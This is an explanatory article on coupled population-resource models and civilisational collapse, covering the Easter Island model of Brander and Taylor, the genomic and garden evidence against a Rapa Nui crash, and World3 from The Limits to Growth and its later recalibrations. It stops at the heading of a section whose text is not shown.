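# Long-run collapse in coupled human-biosphere models: fossil-fuel depletion, biomass overuse and the end of a civilisation

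## What coupled models track and what counts as collapse

Coupled human-biosphere models are sets of equations that describe how a human population, its economy and the natural resources it lives on affect one another, usually over centuries. Researchers use them to study whether a society can outgrow its resources and how it would then collapse. The concern goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, industry and resources up to 2100, brought it to a wide public.

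Motesharrei, Rivas and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling sustainability*, point out that until about 200 years ago people took most of their energy and materials from biomass (wood, crops and other plant and animal matter). After farming began, world population took some 10,000 years to reach one billion, around 1800. It now exceeds eight billion, and coal, oil and gas made much of that growth possible. Those fuels accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, and people are drawing them down in a few centuries. One danger is that the fuel runs out. Another is that people take more from forests and soils than these can replace, perhaps because the fuel is running out. Researchers use the models to work out which of the two could end a civilisation, and how.

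### Stocks, flows and the links between them

A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of people alive or the tonnes of coal in the ground. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or draws it down, such as births per year. In a coupled model every stock has an equation for its rate of change. For a forest and the people who live from it, the equations in words are:

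- yearly change in forest = regrowth − harvest
- yearly change in population = births − deaths

Population and biosphere are coupled because a larger population harvests more, and births and deaths depend on how much of the harvest each person gets. A computer starts from given stocks, calculates the flows, updates every stock for a small step forward in time, and repeats.

*Sustainability, collapse and oscillations of global climate, population and economy* (Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz, 2017) presents a World-Earth model built to study the very long run. The model has five stocks: carbon in plants and soils, carbon in the air, carbon in fossil deposits, people, and physical capital such as buildings and machines. Biomass and fuel supply energy, which determines economic output. People consume part of this output and invest the rest. Births and deaths depend on well-being, which comes from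 consumption per person and, in some settings, directly from the state of living nature. The population shrinks when well-being falls below the break-even level at which births equal deaths.

Most of the models behind climate policy omit part of this loop. Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and vegetation in detail, take human activity as a given input. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out emissions and land-use pathways for the current international round of simulations, running to 2100 with simple extensions to 2500. All of the scenarios assume that climate change does not harm the societies producing the emissions. The practical reason is that separate impact models use the climate results afterwards, but Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption matters most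 in the scenarios with the most warming.

Economic models of climate change tend to leave out feedback on population. In the version of DICE, the best-known of these models, described in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), population starts at 7.75 billion in 2020 and rises by a fixed rule towards 10.8 billion. Warming of 6 °C would cost 12.5% of output but would not change the population. Barrage and Nordhaus take their population figures from United Nations projections, which they say have changed little in recent revisions. Motesharrei and colleagues trusted such projections less, because the UN estimate for 2100 rose by more than two billion between 2004 and 2015. Their more basic objection is that a projection made outside the model cannot respond to anything that happens inside it.

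A second difference that affects collapse is foresight. DICE searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the greatest total welfare over the whole period, so in effect it contains a planner who knows the future. Donges, Heitzig and colleagues (2020), in *Earth system modeling with endogenous and dynamic human societies*, contrast this with models that only step forward in time. In these models, people react to present conditions, and their consumption can lead to a disaster that a planner would have avoided. Coupled models are therefore more prone to collapse because of how they are built. Real societies have some foresight, but clearly less than DICE's planner, so their tendency to collapse presumably lies somewhere between those of the two kinds of model.

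Coupling can also change results in models far more detailed than the World-Earth model. *An overview of FRIDA v2.1* (Schoenberg, Blanz and colleagues, 2025) presents a global model in which births depend on income and women's literacy, while climate affects deaths, harvests and investment. With those links, three of climate researchers' five standard storylines of future development look too optimistic about economic growth.

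### A resource that does not regrow

Fossil fuel is a non-renewable stock, meaning that it does not regrow on the time scale of the model. How long it lasts depends on the rule for using it. A stock of 1,000 units used at 10 units a year runs out after 100 years. If people instead use 1% of the remaining stock each year, they also use 10 units in the first year, but the stock halves about every 69 years and never reaches zero. After a century 368 units are left, and after five centuries about 7.

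Suppose that people have no other resource to live on, and that each needs at least 0.1 unit a year to survive and raise enough children to replace the dead. The 1,000 units are then enough for 10,000 person-years. They can support 100 people for a century or 10 people for a millennium, but they can't support any population forever. Under the 1% rule, the first year's fuel supports 100 people, the fuel used in year 69 supports 50, and after about 460 years there is enough for one. The curve never reaches zero, but beyond that point each year's fuel is too little to support one person.

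Any model with these premises must end in extinction unless something else can replace the fuel or the need per person can shrink towards zero without limit. In the equations of Nitzbon and colleagues, as long as there are people and capital, fuel use continues until the deposit is empty, so a population with no other source of energy must die out. This result follows from the set-up and is not a discovery about fossil fuel. A model can usefully show how fast the population falls, what could replace the fuel, and what happens to the rest of nature in the meantime.

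### A resource that regrows

Forests, soils and fish are renewable stocks, which regrow at a rate that depends on their own size. The usual simple description is logistic growth:

yearly growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the stock, K is the capacity (the most that the land can carry), and r is the growth rate when the stock is small. With r = 0.05 and K = 1,000, a stock of 100 grows by 4.5 units a year because there is little to grow from, and a stock of 900 grows by the same amount because there is little room left. Growth is fastest at a stock of 500, where it reaches 12.5 units a year. That growth is the maximum sustainable harvest, and taking more than that every year will destroy the stock, however large it was at the start. The table shows what happens to a full stock of 1,000 under various fixed harvests, again with 0.1 unit per person.

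| Harvest per year | People supported | Fate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | settles at 600 |
| 12.6 | 126 | gone after about 1,325 years |
| 13 | 130 | gone after about 550 years |
| 14 | 140 | gone after about 286 years |
| 20 | 200 | gone after about 94 years |

The bottom row shows overshoot, a rise in population or consumption above the level that resources can support indefinitely. The land can feed 125 people indefinitely, but 200 can live on it for most of a century by drawing down the stock, and for most of that time no one has to go hungry.

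The harvesting rule also matters. If people take a fixed share of the stock, say 2.5% a year, the stock settles at 500 units and yields 12.5 a year. They would have to take 5% or more to ruin it. In a coupled model, the harvest usually depends on the number of people and the size of the stock, so one question is whether scarcity limits the harvest in time.

Malthus expected population growth to limit itself, because more people would mean less food for each, which would reduce the population again. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a survey of explanations for the collapse of societies, compares this balancing loop with a self-reinforcing one from the economist Ester Boserup. She argued that crowding pushes farmers to invent ways of growing more food, which then supports more people. The Maya built terraces and reservoirs under such pressure. Roman thinks both can be right on different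 time scales, with invention delaying the Malthusian limit but not necessarily removing it.

### Attractors, thresholds and transients

In the forest with a fixed harvest of 12 units, a stock that starts at either 1,000 or 450 units moves to 600 and stays there. A state that a system moves towards and then remains near is called an attractor. If the stock starts at 390, growth falls just short of the harvest, the shortfall widens, and the stock goes to zero, which is the other attractor. The dividing line, at 400, is a threshold. A fire that cut the forest from 600 units to 390 would therefore send the stock to zero, unless people harvested less afterwards.

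Ecologists often use "tipping point" for a limit on the pressure instead of on the stock. In the example, that limit is a harvest of 12.5, above which the system no longer has a healthy state to settle in. Real ecosystems do seem to have alternative states. Shallow lakes are a standard case, which *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cites along with forests and coral reefs. Under the same outside conditions, a lake can stay clear and full of water plants or turbid and full of algae. This evidence comes from single lakes and reefs, and doesn't show that the land surface of the whole planet has a threshold. In the World-Earth model, a planetary threshold is an assumption built into the equations, with a bare "desert state" beyond it.

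An attractor can also be a repeating cycle. People multiply and thin out the forest, their numbers then fall, the forest recovers, and the population grows again. If these swings die away, the system is heading for a steady state; if they persist, the cycle is the attractor.

A transient is the path a system follows before it reaches an attractor, and it can be very long. With a harvest of 13, the forest takes about 550 years to disappear. It spends 314 of them between 600 and 400 units, shrinking at its slowest by half a unit a year, and someone with a few decades of records from this period would probably judge it stable. The last 400 units then disappear in less than 120 years, with no increase in the harvest. *Characterizing Long Transients in Consumer–Resource Systems With Group Defense* (Arroyo-Esquivel, Hastings and Baskett, 2022) studies more elaborate cases in which a system looks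 stable for a long time before it shifts. This makes it hard to predict a society's future from its recent past, since steady population and output can precede either collapse or lasting stability.

### What it would mean to end a civilisation

"The end of a civilisation" can mean several things, which need not happen together. The simplest is extinction. A large fall in population is much less severe. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people within a few years, but most of Europe's kingdoms and its church survived. A society can also lose its institutions and technology while many of its people survive. The Maya abandoned most of the great cities of their southern lowlands about a thousand years ago, but millions of people still speak Mayan languages. Finally, a society may lose the ability to recover because the survivors lack the soil, fuel or knowledge to rebuild.

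Archaeologists mostly define collapse in terms of institutions. Roman uses the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Its signs include the decline of central control, specialised work, trade, monumental building and the flow of information. Models with only a few stocks include none of these. The World-Earth model tracks people and capital but keeps the productivity of its energy sectors fixed, so if 99% of the population died, the survivors would still work as skilfully as before. Such a model can represent extinction and a large fall in population. It can also represent part of the loss of the ability to recover, when a forest has crossed its threshold or a deposit is empty. It cannot support conclusions about governments or know-how.

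Roman describes the decline of the Roman Empire as a collapse that unfolded over 400 years, which is hard to call "rapid". A relative measure is more useful for models, so collapse here means a fall in population, output or living nature that is fast compared with the growth before it. A slow decline is a fall in population that takes many centuries and has no sudden break. Biosphere collapse is the narrower case in which the renewable land stock drops to near zero.

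Resource scarcity is a popular explanation for historical collapses, but Roman finds it weak on its own. Societies have always dealt with shortages by organising labour, administration and invention around them, so scarcity tends at first to make a society more complex. This is an objection to any model whose people never change their behaviour. The objection is weaker when people adapt by clearing more land or cutting more wood, because their response to one shortage then depletes another stock.

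### What small models are good for

Nitzbon and colleagues aim to understand the possible end states qualitatively, not to make quantitative predictions. Because their model has only five equations, they can vary the uncertain parameters one at a time and see which ones switch the outcome from survival to collapse. This is hard to do with a large model. Roman warns that a simulation with very many adjustable parts may become an exercise in curve-fitting, since quite different assumptions could reproduce the same record. But small models are crude. The World-Earth model has one forest, one kind of person and no countries.

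These models can't predict when a collapse will happen. In the table above, raising the harvest from 12 to 13 units causes a collapse, and raising it from 13 to 14 brings the collapse forward by more than 250 years. Each step is a change of about 8%, and nobody knows the growth rate or capacity of the world's vegetation that precisely, let alone how people will use it over the next five centuries. A result such as "this society dies out after 2,000 years" is best read as "this society dies out slowly", and the order of events is more reliable than their timing.

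Even the order depends on the equations being roughly right. Critics have long doubted the long-range predictions of models like the one behind *The Limits to Growth*. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) recounts the defenders' answer that most runs end in collapse under many different assumptions. This gives some reassurance about the choice of numbers but hardly any about the structure, because runs of the same equations share whatever mistakes the equations contain. A better test is to build models on different principles and see which results still hold.

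## The Easter Island model: people and one renewable resource

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is a small Pacific island about 3,700 km west of South America. Polynesian settlers carved hundreds of giant stone statues there, but the Dutch crews who landed in 1722 found only about 3,000 people and hardly any trees. Many scholars inferred that a larger and richer society had cut down its forest and then collapsed. Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* (2005) made this story famous. Diamond presented the islanders as a people who had destroyed themselves by overusing their resources, and as a warning to the modern world. Newer evidence points to a different history, as Marshall (2026) reports in *What really happened on Easter Island?*

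Seven years before Diamond's book, the economists Brander and Taylor modelled the story in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998). Their model has two stocks, people and one renewable resource. HANDY is a later, related model.

### The two equations

Let L be the number of people and S the resource, which stands for the island's forest and soil together. Time runs in decades:

- change in S = r × S × (1 − S/K) − α × β × L × S
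- change in L = L × (b − d + φ × α × β × S)

The first equation is logistic growth minus the harvest. One person working full-time gathers α × S units in a decade, so the same effort brings in less as the forest thins. People spend a fixed share β of their working time on the harvest and the rest on tools, houses and statues.

Anyone may use the resource for free, which economists call open access. The price of food therefore covers only the labour of getting it. People in the model do not plan ahead, and no one gains by sparing a tree that a neighbour can cut tomorrow.

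In the second equation, b and d are the birth and death rates of people who harvest nothing. Since d is larger than b, a population with no harvest shrinks. Each person's harvest, α × β × S, raises births or lowers deaths, and φ sets the size of this effect. More food per head always means faster population growth, as Malthus assumed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Easter Island |
|---|---|---|
| K | capacity, and the stock when settlers arrive | 12,000 units |
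| r | regrowth rate of a small stock | 0.04 (4% per decade) |
| α | harvest per worker and unit of stock | 0.00001 |
| β | share of labour spent on the harvest | 0.4 |
| b − d | population growth without any harvest | −0.1 (−10% per decade) |
| φ | effect of the harvest per head on growth | 4 |
| L at the start | settlers | 40 |

The unit of resource is arbitrary, so Brander and Taylor chose a capacity numerically similar to the population. They set α so that a household in the full forest could feed itself in about 20% of its working time, which left plenty of time for carving statues. With these values the population never grows faster than 1% a year, in line with estimates for other Neolithic peoples.

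### Where the system settles

The population stays constant when the harvest per head exactly offsets the underlying loss of 10% a decade. That happens at a stock of

S* = (d − b) / (φ × α × β) = 0.1 / 0.000016 = 6,250 units

The resource stays constant when the harvest equals regrowth. At a stock of 6,250, this requires a population of

L* = (r / (α × β)) × (1 − S*/K) = 10,000 × 0.479 ≈ 4,792 people

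Regrowth does not appear in the formula for S*, so a faster-growing forest supports more people but leaves each of them no better fed, because the population grows until the extra food per person is gone. Better tools can even reduce the population. If α doubles, people thin the forest to a level where it produces less, and the stock settles at 3,125 units and the population at about 3,700.

If the island's capacity is below 6,250 units, even an untouched forest yields too little per person, and the settlers die out. Above that capacity, any starting point with some people and some forest leads to the same steady state. The harvest shrinks in proportion to the stock, so people never take the last tree. The model has no threshold beyond which the forest is lost, and it cannot produce a biosphere collapse. With the Easter Island values, any fall in population occurs on the way to the steady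 state.

### The simulated rise and fall

Brander and Taylor started their simulation with 40 settlers landing on the island, which they dated to about 400. For some 300 years the settlers had little effect on the resource. The population then grew quickly, and the stock fell for about 800 years. Roughly 900 years after the landing, the population was about 10,000, more than twice the number the island could support indefinitely. The stock was lowest about 250 years later, close to 1500, and then began to recover, but the population kept falling. The simulated population was about 3,800 in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, while visitors in those years estimated about 3,000 and 2,000.

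The archaeological evidence available in the 1990s seemed to fit this account. Pollen showed that the forest was shrinking by about AD 900 and that the palms were gone by about 1400. Islanders carved most of the statues between 1100 and 1500. Archaeologists also found a new spearhead-like tool, fortified dwellings and what they took for signs of cannibalism, all dating from about 1500 onward.

The model fits Easter Island's history less closely than it first appears to. The simulated resource falls to a little under 40% of its capacity at its lowest, whereas the real palm forest vanished. Counting soil as part of the resource makes this difference less clear but doesn't remove it. The simulated population takes about 200 years to double for the last time before its peak, and about 350 years to halve afterwards. By the definitions used here, that is a slow decline rather than a collapse, and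 it is very different from the sudden ruin described in Diamond's book.

### Slow palms and fast palms

The population overshoots because the forest responds slowly to harvesting. When the simulated population first passes the sustainable level of 4,792, the forest stock is still at about 84% of capacity. Food is plentiful, so the population keeps growing by about 0.6% a year. The full effect of the existing harvest takes centuries to appear in the forest, and by then the population has doubled.

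When the resource regrows quickly, its stock adjusts almost at once to the number of people. Brander and Taylor repeated the simulation with the regrowth rate r raised from 0.04 to 0.35 and everything else unchanged. The population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a drop of less than 1%. They judged that archaeologists would not notice the dip even at regrowth rates of 0.15 or 0.2.

They used this result to explain why Easter Island seemed to have fared worse than the other large islands of Polynesia. Its palm, which they identified as the Chilean wine palm, takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, compared with seven to ten years for the coconut and Fiji fan palms common elsewhere. A slow palm also discourages planting, since islanders who survived infancy typically lived only about 30 years. Few of them would have noticed the forest shrinking, because the simulated forest lost at most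 5% of its size in a lifetime.

Polynesia also has 12 "mystery islands", where people once settled but had left or died out before Europeans came. All but one have a small carrying capacity, which Brander and Taylor suggested was below the minimum needed for a lasting population.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Brander and Taylor called their conversion of fruiting ages into growth rates "very rough", and they acknowledged that differences in social institutions might explain the contrast equally well. Diamond instead stressed that the island is cool, dry and remote, so its trees grow back slowly whatever their species. The model can fit almost any outcome if both r and K are free to vary from island to island.

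### The evidence of the genomes

Archaeologists have since moved the settlement date from about 400 to about 1250, and with this change alone the model no longer fits. If the same 40 settlers land in 1250, the equations give about 2,600 people in 1722, which is close to what the Dutch saw. But about 92% of the resource is left, so the island is still covered in forest, and the population keeps growing for more than three centuries after that.

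In the popular version of the story, about 15,000 islanders suffered famine and war in the 1600s, and 10–20% of them survived. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sequencing the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to Paris in the 1870s and 1930s. These people probably lived after the supposed crash but before the slave raids of the 1860s.

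In a small population, people share many recent ancestors, and neighbouring genetic variants tend to stay together. The strength of this association across a set of genomes gives a rough history of the breeding population's size. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found a low point about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 islanders' births, which fits the arrival of a few founders. The population then grew steadily.

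Because different population histories can leave similar genetic patterns, they also simulated genomes under many histories. Each had a bottleneck at settlement, and some had a second one later. The real genomes best matched the histories without a second bottleneck, and did not match those in which only 10–50% of the people survived the second bottleneck.

This is strong evidence against the crash in Diamond's story, but the method could not exclude a fall that more than half the population survived. It also shows only the relative size of the breeding population, not the number of people. The simulated crashes were sudden, whereas the population in Brander and Taylor's model falls by about three-fifths over more than 400 years. The study did not directly test such a gradual decline, but a decline of that kind fits poorly with steady growth until the 1860s.

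### The evidence of the gardens

A second study examined how many people the island could feed. Islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where a layer of stones keeps the soil moist, reduces temperature swings and releases nutrients. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) mapped these gardens using short-wave infrared satellite images, which show differences in moisture and minerals. They trained a machine-learning program on places they had surveyed on foot, including 40 garden plots, and it classified land correctly about 82% of the time. After removing obvious errors by hand, they found 0.76 km² of gardens. An earlier, much less accurate satellite study had found between 4.9 and 21.1 km².

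From this area they calculated that the gardens could feed at most 3,901 people, compared with about 16,000 on the older map. Their middle estimate was about 2,000. Adding 50% for fish and other crops gave about 3,000, the same as the early European estimates.

The calculation appears to contain a unit error, because 0.76 km² is 76 hectares but the published table calculates food production from 760 hectares. With 76 hectares, the same yields support at most about 390 people. Europeans saw several times that number, so either the map misses most of the gardens or the islanders got most of their food elsewhere. Either way, the mapped area can't set an upper limit on the population.

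Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* (2024) summarises other objections from critics, who said that the map omits known gardens, such as those on the slopes of a large volcano, and that the study ignores other kinds of farming. Davis and colleagues note that modern building and farming have disturbed about 25 km² of the island, though they think this destroyed few gardens. They add that the plots may not all have been in use at the same time, and that the absolute population before European contact is unknown. The new map casts doubt on the older estimates of garden area, but the main evidence against a crash comes from the genomes.

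### Rats, people and drought

Researchers agree that the forest disappeared but disagree about how far people were responsible. Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025) gives an estimate of 15 million palms before settlement, compared with a few isolated trees in 1722.

The settlers brought Polynesian rats, which eat palm nuts. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, modelled the rats' spread and found that their population could reach 11.2 million within 47 years. If the rats ate 95% of the nuts, the forest could not regenerate. Hunt and Lipo also found that rat bones from excavations at Anakena became 93% scarcer over time, which counts against the idea that hungry islanders turned to rats once other food ran out.

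The paper answers critics such as Mieth and Bork, who argued in 2010 that rats mattered little compared with people. In Hunt and Lipo's account, the settlers share responsibility because they cleared the standing trees while rats stopped regrowth. Their simulation shows what rats could have done, but estimating how many nuts the rats actually ate requires evidence from excavated nuts and pollen. Hunt and Lipo also co-authored the garden study, so much of the recent case against a self-inflicted collapse comes from one group, although an entirely separate team produced the genome study.

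Climate may also have played a part. Researchers at the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory took sediment cores from two of the island's wetlands and concluded that the islanders had adapted to a drought lasting centuries and had not collapsed, according to a Hungarian news report, ma.hu's *Új bizonyítékok cáfolják, hogy mi történt valójában a Húsvét-szigeten*. Brander and Taylor's model keeps r and K constant, so it leaves out drought as well as rats.

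### Fitting a history that probably did not happen

Brander and Taylor's mathematics is sound. Their steady state follows from the equations, and slow regrowth does produce overshoot. They took the model's good match with the island's past as "tentative support" for their theory, but later evidence has largely overturned the reconstruction of that past they used. A model with half a dozen adjustable parameters can fairly easily reproduce one rise and one fall, whether or not they happened.

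Models with different equations can fit the same mistaken history. *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (2010) makes the number of people the island can support proportional to its trees. It leaves out fishing on the grounds that islanders without wood for boats could not fully exploit the sea. But according to dietary studies that Davis and colleagues cite, 35–45% of the islanders' food came from the sea.

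The model's weakest assumption is that people and forest must decline together. If rats ate nearly all the nuts, r would fall towards zero, and since L* is proportional to r, the model's islanders would have almost nothing to live on. The real islanders lost their forest but, as far as we can tell from their genomes, kept growing in number. They burned palms to fertilise the poor soil, then covered plots with stones when fertility fell. Clearing trees also made room for crops, so the loss of one resource partly created another. The model can't represent this because it treats forest and soil as a single stock.

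The island's best-documented population collapse had outside causes. In 1862 and 1863 Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders, and smallpox killed most of those who remained. By 1877 the population was 111. In the newspaper column *Rapa Nui's Ruin Wasn't 'Ecocide.' Stop Blaming The Victims*, Eyre (2026) argues that colonisers destroyed the population and then convinced the world that the islanders had done it themselves.

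*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* treats the supposed earlier crash as disproved but still credits Brander and Taylor with a model that yields either a collapse or a steady state from very few parameters. That credit is fair as a judgement of theory, because the model shows how open access, slow regrowth and food-driven population growth can together produce overshoot. Any actual case needs separate evidence for all three.

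Brander and Taylor proposed several other cases but did not simulate them. In southern Mesopotamia, irrigation left salt in the soil, and harvests per unit of land around the city of Ur fell by about half in some 300 years. Drought also played a part for the Maya and for the Chaco people of the American Southwest, and its effects are hard to separate from those of overuse. Brander and Taylor warned against applying the model unchanged to the modern world, because it omits technical progress and the fall in birth rates in rich countries.

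Overuse of renewable resources remains common. Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, when stocks had dropped below 5% of their 1960 level. Newfoundlanders could buy food from elsewhere, and no famine followed.

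## World3: resource depletion in The Limits to Growth

World3, a computer model from 1972, covers the whole industrial world and makes it depend on a nonrenewable resource, unlike the renewable one that supports Brander and Taylor's islanders. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers, William Behrens and others built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and presented it in *The Limits to Growth*. The Club of Rome, a private group concerned with long-term global problems, commissioned the study. In the book's best-known run, depletion of the resource brings down industry, then farming, and finally the population.

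### Five sectors and one resource

World3 simulates population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Population and capital drive growth through self-reinforcing loops, because more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. Limits on farmland and resources, along with the build-up of pollution, work against both loops.

The model has a single non-renewable resource that combines metals, other minerals and fuels. Coal can therefore replace copper freely, but nothing outside the stock can replace either. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and materials, thought this lumping meaningless. He pointed out that oil is fairly limited but has many substitutes, whereas phosphate rock has none but is immensely abundant.

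The World3 team measured the resource stock in tonnes and had mostly metals in mind, according to the notes to a later software version, OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.NR_Resource_Utilization*. Its developers think fossil fuels would be a better focus today. Meadows and colleagues wrote that nuclear fission had "already lifted the impending limit of fossil fuel resources". World3's resource crisis is a shortage of materials in general, and it applies to fuel mainly because fuel, like ore, becomes harder to extract as the best deposits run out.

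Yearly resource use is the population multiplied by use per person, which rises with industrial output per person. At an output of $200 per person a year, in the dollars of the time, each person uses 0.85 units, where 1 unit is the world average in 1970. At $400, each person uses 2.6 units. Use per person levels off at 7 units, about the American level in 1970.

### How the standard run unfolds

The standard run assumes that people go on behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. In 1970 the resource stock is still at about 95% of its 1900 level, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use. But the economy suffers long before the stock is empty, because extraction takes up more and more capital. WorldDynamics, an open-source version of the model, lists the equations from the team's technical report of 1974. When all capital is in use, the one for industry is:

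industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − share of capital needed for extraction) / 3

So every $3 of capital outside extraction produces $1 of goods a year. The second column of the table comes from the model, and the other two follow from it.

| Resource remaining | Capital needed for extraction | Yearly output per $100 of capital | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–100% | 5% | $31.70 | +4.6% |
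| 50% | 10% | $30.00 | +4.0% |
| 40% | 20% | $26.70 | +2.7% |
| 30% | 50% | $16.70 | −1.0% |
| 20% | 70% | $10.00 | −3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | $3.30 | −5.9% |
| 0% | 100% | $0 | −7.1% |

The last column assumes that society reinvests 37% of industrial output. In World3, this is the share left when consumption takes 43% and farming and services take 10% each. In the software company Wolfram's version of the model, industrial capital lasts 14 years, so about 7% of the stock wears out every year.

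Depletion has no effect on the economy until 40% of the resource is gone. After that, extraction ties up more capital, so the same total capital stock produces fewer goods. Investment gets whatever is left after consumption, farming and services, so most of the lost output comes out of investment. When about a third of the resource remains, new investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out, and industry starts to shrink.

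Farming suffers next, because it depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. In the model's yield table, land with $40 of these inputs per hectare produces three times as much as land with none, and land with $120 produces 4.4 times as much. When food is short, World3 allocates more industrial output to farming, raising its share from 10% to 20% if people have only half the food they want. This reduces investment further, and capital then stops growing when 40% of the resource remains.

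Finally, deaths rise. World3 multiplies life expectancy by a factor that is 1 at a subsistence diet of 230 kg of plant food a year, 1.2 at twice that amount and 0.5 at half. Good health services can double life expectancy, but they too depend on industry. The population keeps growing for a while after output peaks, because many people are young and family habits change slowly, so food per person keeps falling.

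In the 1974 technical report, output per head peaks in 2015 at about $375 and population peaks in 2030 at seven billion, a number the real world has already passed. By the time output peaks, the modelled world uses resources about four times as fast as in 1970. At that rate, a tenth of the original stock lasts six or seven years, compared with 26 years at the 1970 rate. The stock can therefore fall from 40% to 30% of its original size in less than a decade, which cuts the output of a given amount of capital by three-eighths. Without investment, half of the capital also wears out in ten years. Because both processes are fast, the decline takes decades rather than centuries.

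In World3's standard run, industrial society ends and the population falls greatly, but it does not go extinct. Land in the model still yields some food without industrial inputs, as it did for most of history, so a population can survive after the resource is depleted.

### What happens when the resource is not the limit

Meadows and colleagues then changed the assumptions to see whether growth could continue. Unless the table says otherwise, the changes begin in 1975.

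| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| none | resource depletion |
| twice the resources from the start | pollution |
| twice the resources, and a quarter as much needed per unit of output | pollution |
| the same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | shortage of farmland and food |
| the same, with crop yields doubled as well | pollution |
| all of these and perfect birth control | depletion, pollution and loss of food together |
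| constant population only | resource depletion |
| constant population, and constant capital from 1985 | policy; industry later declines through depletion |
| constant population, constant capital from 1990, recycling, cleaner industry, soil care and longer-lasting goods | policy; no collapse by 2100 |

Doubling the resource helps so little because use grows exponentially. A stock worth 250 years of present use lasts only 60 years if use grows by 4% a year, and a stock twice as large lasts 76. In the model, the extra years of growth produce enough pollution to cause a collapse.

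The evidence for that pollution crisis is weak. Meadows and colleagues described the effect of worldwide pollution on human life as almost totally unknown. They guessed that ten times the 1970 level would hardly matter and that a hundred times would matter a great deal. In the equations, a hundredfold rise cuts life expectancy by 80%. If the true effect is much smaller, some other limit would have to stop growth in the runs with plentiful resources.

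In a later version of the doubled-resources run, the share of capital needed for extraction also stays low for longer. According to the notes to OpenModelica's *Scenario 2*, extraction still takes only 5% of capital when 80% of the larger stock is gone, and 10% when 90% is gone. This run therefore tests the combined effect of more resources and less capital-intensive extraction.

The run with a constant population is the best test of whether depletion alone can cause collapse. Since there are no extra people to feed, income and industry grow faster than before, and then depletion causes industry to collapse suddenly. The death rate rises, but the population can't fall because an artificial rule sets births equal to deaths. In World3, depletion is therefore enough to make industry collapse, although industry can also collapse without it.

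This result comes largely from the extraction table, which assigns all capital to extraction when the resource reaches zero. The model has no substitute material or energy source, so its industrial economy must end once the stock is gone. The speed of the fall also depends on how much growth came before. When Meadows and colleagues held both population and capital constant, there was no severe collapse, and industrial output declined more gradually.

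The fully stabilised run still uses up resources, but slowly enough for technology and industry to adjust. Its population is slightly larger than in 1970, and industrial output per head is three times as high. Another variant assumes voluntary two-child families and controlled investment. If these policies start in 2000 rather than earlier, about as much of the resource is used in 25 years as would be used in 125 with the earlier start, and shortages of food and resources appear before 2100.

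### Comparisons with later data

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict a collapse by 2000, though many people came to believe it had. One reason was a table of known reserves, which gave oil 31 years at constant use and 20 years with growing use. World3 itself used the much larger 250-year stock. In *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with thirty years of reality*, Turner (2008) corrected this belief and found that the standard run fitted data for 1970–2000 best. He reached the same conclusion with 40 years of data in 2012, and linked the modelled collapse to the rising cost of obtaining oil. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), he argued that preparing for a collapse might matter more than trying to avoid one.

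Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) reached a different result. It compared data on ten variables, from fertility to the ecological footprint, with four scenarios from the model's 2005 version. The data came closest to the scenario with doubled resources and the one with exceptionally rapid technical progress. According to Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, pollution causes a collapse in the doubled-resources scenario, while the rising cost of technology leads to declines but no collapse in the technology scenario.

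Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. They used a computer to adjust 35 of its parameters so that the results matched eight data series, mostly covering the past 50 years, as closely as possible. Fossil fuel use stood in for all non-renewable resources, and carbon dioxide in the air for all pollution. Their overall measure of error was 18% lower than in the standard run. The adjusted model still collapses because of resource depletion, starting between 2024 and 2030.

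There are several reasons to doubt that date and cause. The adjusted model fits the resource data slightly worse than the standard run, with an error of 0.76 against 0.70, and most of its overall improvement in fit comes from industry, services and pollution. The adjustment also raised the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. The longer delay helps push the pollution crisis far into the future and leave depletion as the cause, but 50 years of data can hardly establish a delay of more than a century. Another adjusted value makes the labour force 2% larger than the population aged 15 to 64.

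The largest reported change is a rise in the life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15, but the starting value of 2 years is probably an error. Capital in World3 produces at most a third of its own value each year. If half of it wore out every year, industry would shrink even if people reinvested everything it made. The adjusted figure is close to the 14 years in Wolfram's version, so the adjustment may only have restored the usual value.

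*A New Calculation of Global Trends*, an article published on the Seneca Effect blog about two years after the recalibration, adds world motor-vehicle production to the recalibrated curves, which imply a marked slump in 2025 or earlier. Vehicle production did not follow the modelled fall. This is only one industry, and Nebel and colleagues had warned against relying on the timing of the peaks, but the model did badly in a rare test of the downward part of the curve.

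### Why a good fit says little about the fall

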